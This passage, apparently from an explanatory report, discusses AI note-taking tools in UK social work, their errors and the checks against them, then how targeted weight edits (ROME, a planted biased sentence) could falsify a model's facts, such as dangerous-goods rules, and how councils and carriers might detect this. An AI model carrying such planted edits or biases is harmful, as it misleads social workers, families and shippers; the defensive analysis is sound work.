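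The interviews can't show how common such errors are, because the sample is small and people were describing what they remembered. Bruff says nobody reported uncorrected errors in their own records, though some had seen possible ones in colleagues' work. Councils mostly measure time saved, and Parker notes they have no detailed comparison of how accurate or biased different tools are. She also accepts that the tools, used responsibly, might write notes at least as good as an overstretched social worker's.

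Social workers were enthusiastic about the tools. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and some could finish work at a normal hour for the first time in years. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that about 300 of his staff regularly use a tool called Magic Notes. They must edit every note before copying it into the case system, and managers also check the notes' quality.

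### Checking a note when no database holds the answer

A knowledge graph would not help verify an AI-written case note that says a particular father lost his temper, because no reference work records such events. The trusted sources are the recording and the social worker's memory, whereas a pharmacist can compare a dose with a published limit.

The recording is the stronger of the two because it doesn't fade, and a council could hash it at the end of the visit to expose later tampering. Software could then require every sentence in the note to link to a moment in the recording. No moment would have supported the invented suicidal thoughts. Omissions and transcription errors are harder to find this way. If the tool dropped "never" from "I've never thought of hurting myself", the note would match the transcript, and only someone who listened again or remembered the conversation would notice.

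Even a perfect recording proves only what people said. A parent may lie, and a note that turns "she says he has stopped drinking" into "he has stopped drinking" records a claim as a fact. Recording can also change the conversation. Social workers told the institute that some children were uneasy about being recorded after bad experiences in police interviews. They also said they wouldn't record people with paranoia or schizophrenia. Without a recording, the social worker has to write the note from memory, without the tool.

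In practice, some social workers skim the AI-written note for two minutes, while others check it line by line and save no time. They may have time for a full check, though. In a pilot in Swindon that the government cites, the average assessment conversation lasted 30 minutes with an AI tool, and writing it up took 1.5 hours instead of 4. Listening to the whole recording again would use half an hour of the 2.5 hours saved on writing.

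That check also affects whether people accept the tools. Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read one of three versions of a needs assessment: a social worker took notes by hand, an AI tool took them and the social worker checked the summary, or the tool took them and the text mentioned no check. Opinions of the checked version were broadly favourable, and on some points better than for handwritten notes, but they fell sharply when no check was mentioned. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) covers the same subject. The experiment measured trust, so a two-minute skim might reassure people as much as a careful review would.

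An uncorrected error in an AI-written case note can reach a court. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a warning that the tools are already affecting the integrity of documents and pose significant risks to family justice. A judge reading a case note usually cannot tell which sentences a model wrote. Restoring an older version of the tool would not correct the notes already on file, just as it would not correct wrong doses in hospital charts. A council could find the affected notes only if it had marked each note with the version of the tool that produced it.

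Of the three protections, social work has one in the social worker, who monitors the output, and possibly a second in the recording, which could serve as a trusted source. None of these accounts describes how councils check updates to the tools.

The Department for Education issued *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) jointly with the health department on 20 November. This non-statutory guidance covers children's and adults' services in England. According to the press release, the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), the guidance sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. The release also promotes the time savings in Swindon but gives no error rates. Agencies that work on the same case still have different rules. Bruff found that some councils had banned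 the tools for statutory work, and some police forces had banned them from joint meetings with social workers and children.

### From drug doses to customs codes and families

None of the work on these three cases tests a targeted edit, so any judgement about logistics or social care has to start from experiments on medical and general facts.

The attack should also work in logistics. ROME doesn't depend on anything medical, and a dangerous-goods rule has much the same form as the general facts that Meng and colleagues edited. For example, lithium-ion batteries shipped on their own (UN 3480) may not travel as cargo on passenger aircraft, and an attacker could try to edit the model so that it outputs the opposite. Changing a customs code is less certain to work because, as with doses, success rates for other facts may not apply to numbers.

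Hashes, signatures and attestation work the same way whatever the file contains, so they have the same strengths and weaknesses in logistics and social care as in medicine. Broad exams would miss one altered transport rule for the same arithmetical reason that they miss one altered dose.

Testing before release could be easier in logistics than in medicine. The official list of dangerous goods is finite, so a carrier can ask about every entry instead of a sample. If the list had 3,000 entries and the carrier asked about each by number and again by name, in case an edit affected only one of the two, the 6,000 questions would take 100 minutes at one per second.

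The high false-alarm rate of the medical knowledge-graph screen probably doesn't carry over to such lists, because software that looks up a UN number in a complete table doesn't have to extract claims from free text or deal with missing entries. A lookup is not enough for customs codes, because an attacker who wanted a lower duty would choose a real code, which the lookup would accept. Somebody would still have to decide whether the code fits the goods.

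Some social care tools also answer factual questions. Peterborough council built an assistant called Hey Geraldine from the knowledge of an experienced occupational therapist, and it has answered more than 1,200 questions from staff. An attacker who edited its model could make it give bad advice about equipment, much as an attacker could make a hospital's model recommend a wrong dose. To detect this, the council could compare the assistant's answers with ones the therapist has approved.

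Case notes are different because the model's weights hold no facts about a family absent from its training data, so an attacker would have none to overwrite. An attacker could more plausibly target how the model portrays groups of people in general. Chen and colleagues planted a single sexist sentence in a model, which also made its other answers about gender more biased. The effect on summaries of a conversation might be smaller, but Parker warns that a slight, persistent gender bias in summaries may be harder for a social worker to spot than a plain error.

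A council could test for that kind of bias without knowing the truth about any real family. It could have actors record a scripted conversation twice, with the mother's and father's roles swapped the second time, and compare the tool's two notes. Checking the notes against the script would also show what the tool had invented or left out, and the council could run the same recordings through every update before social workers used it.
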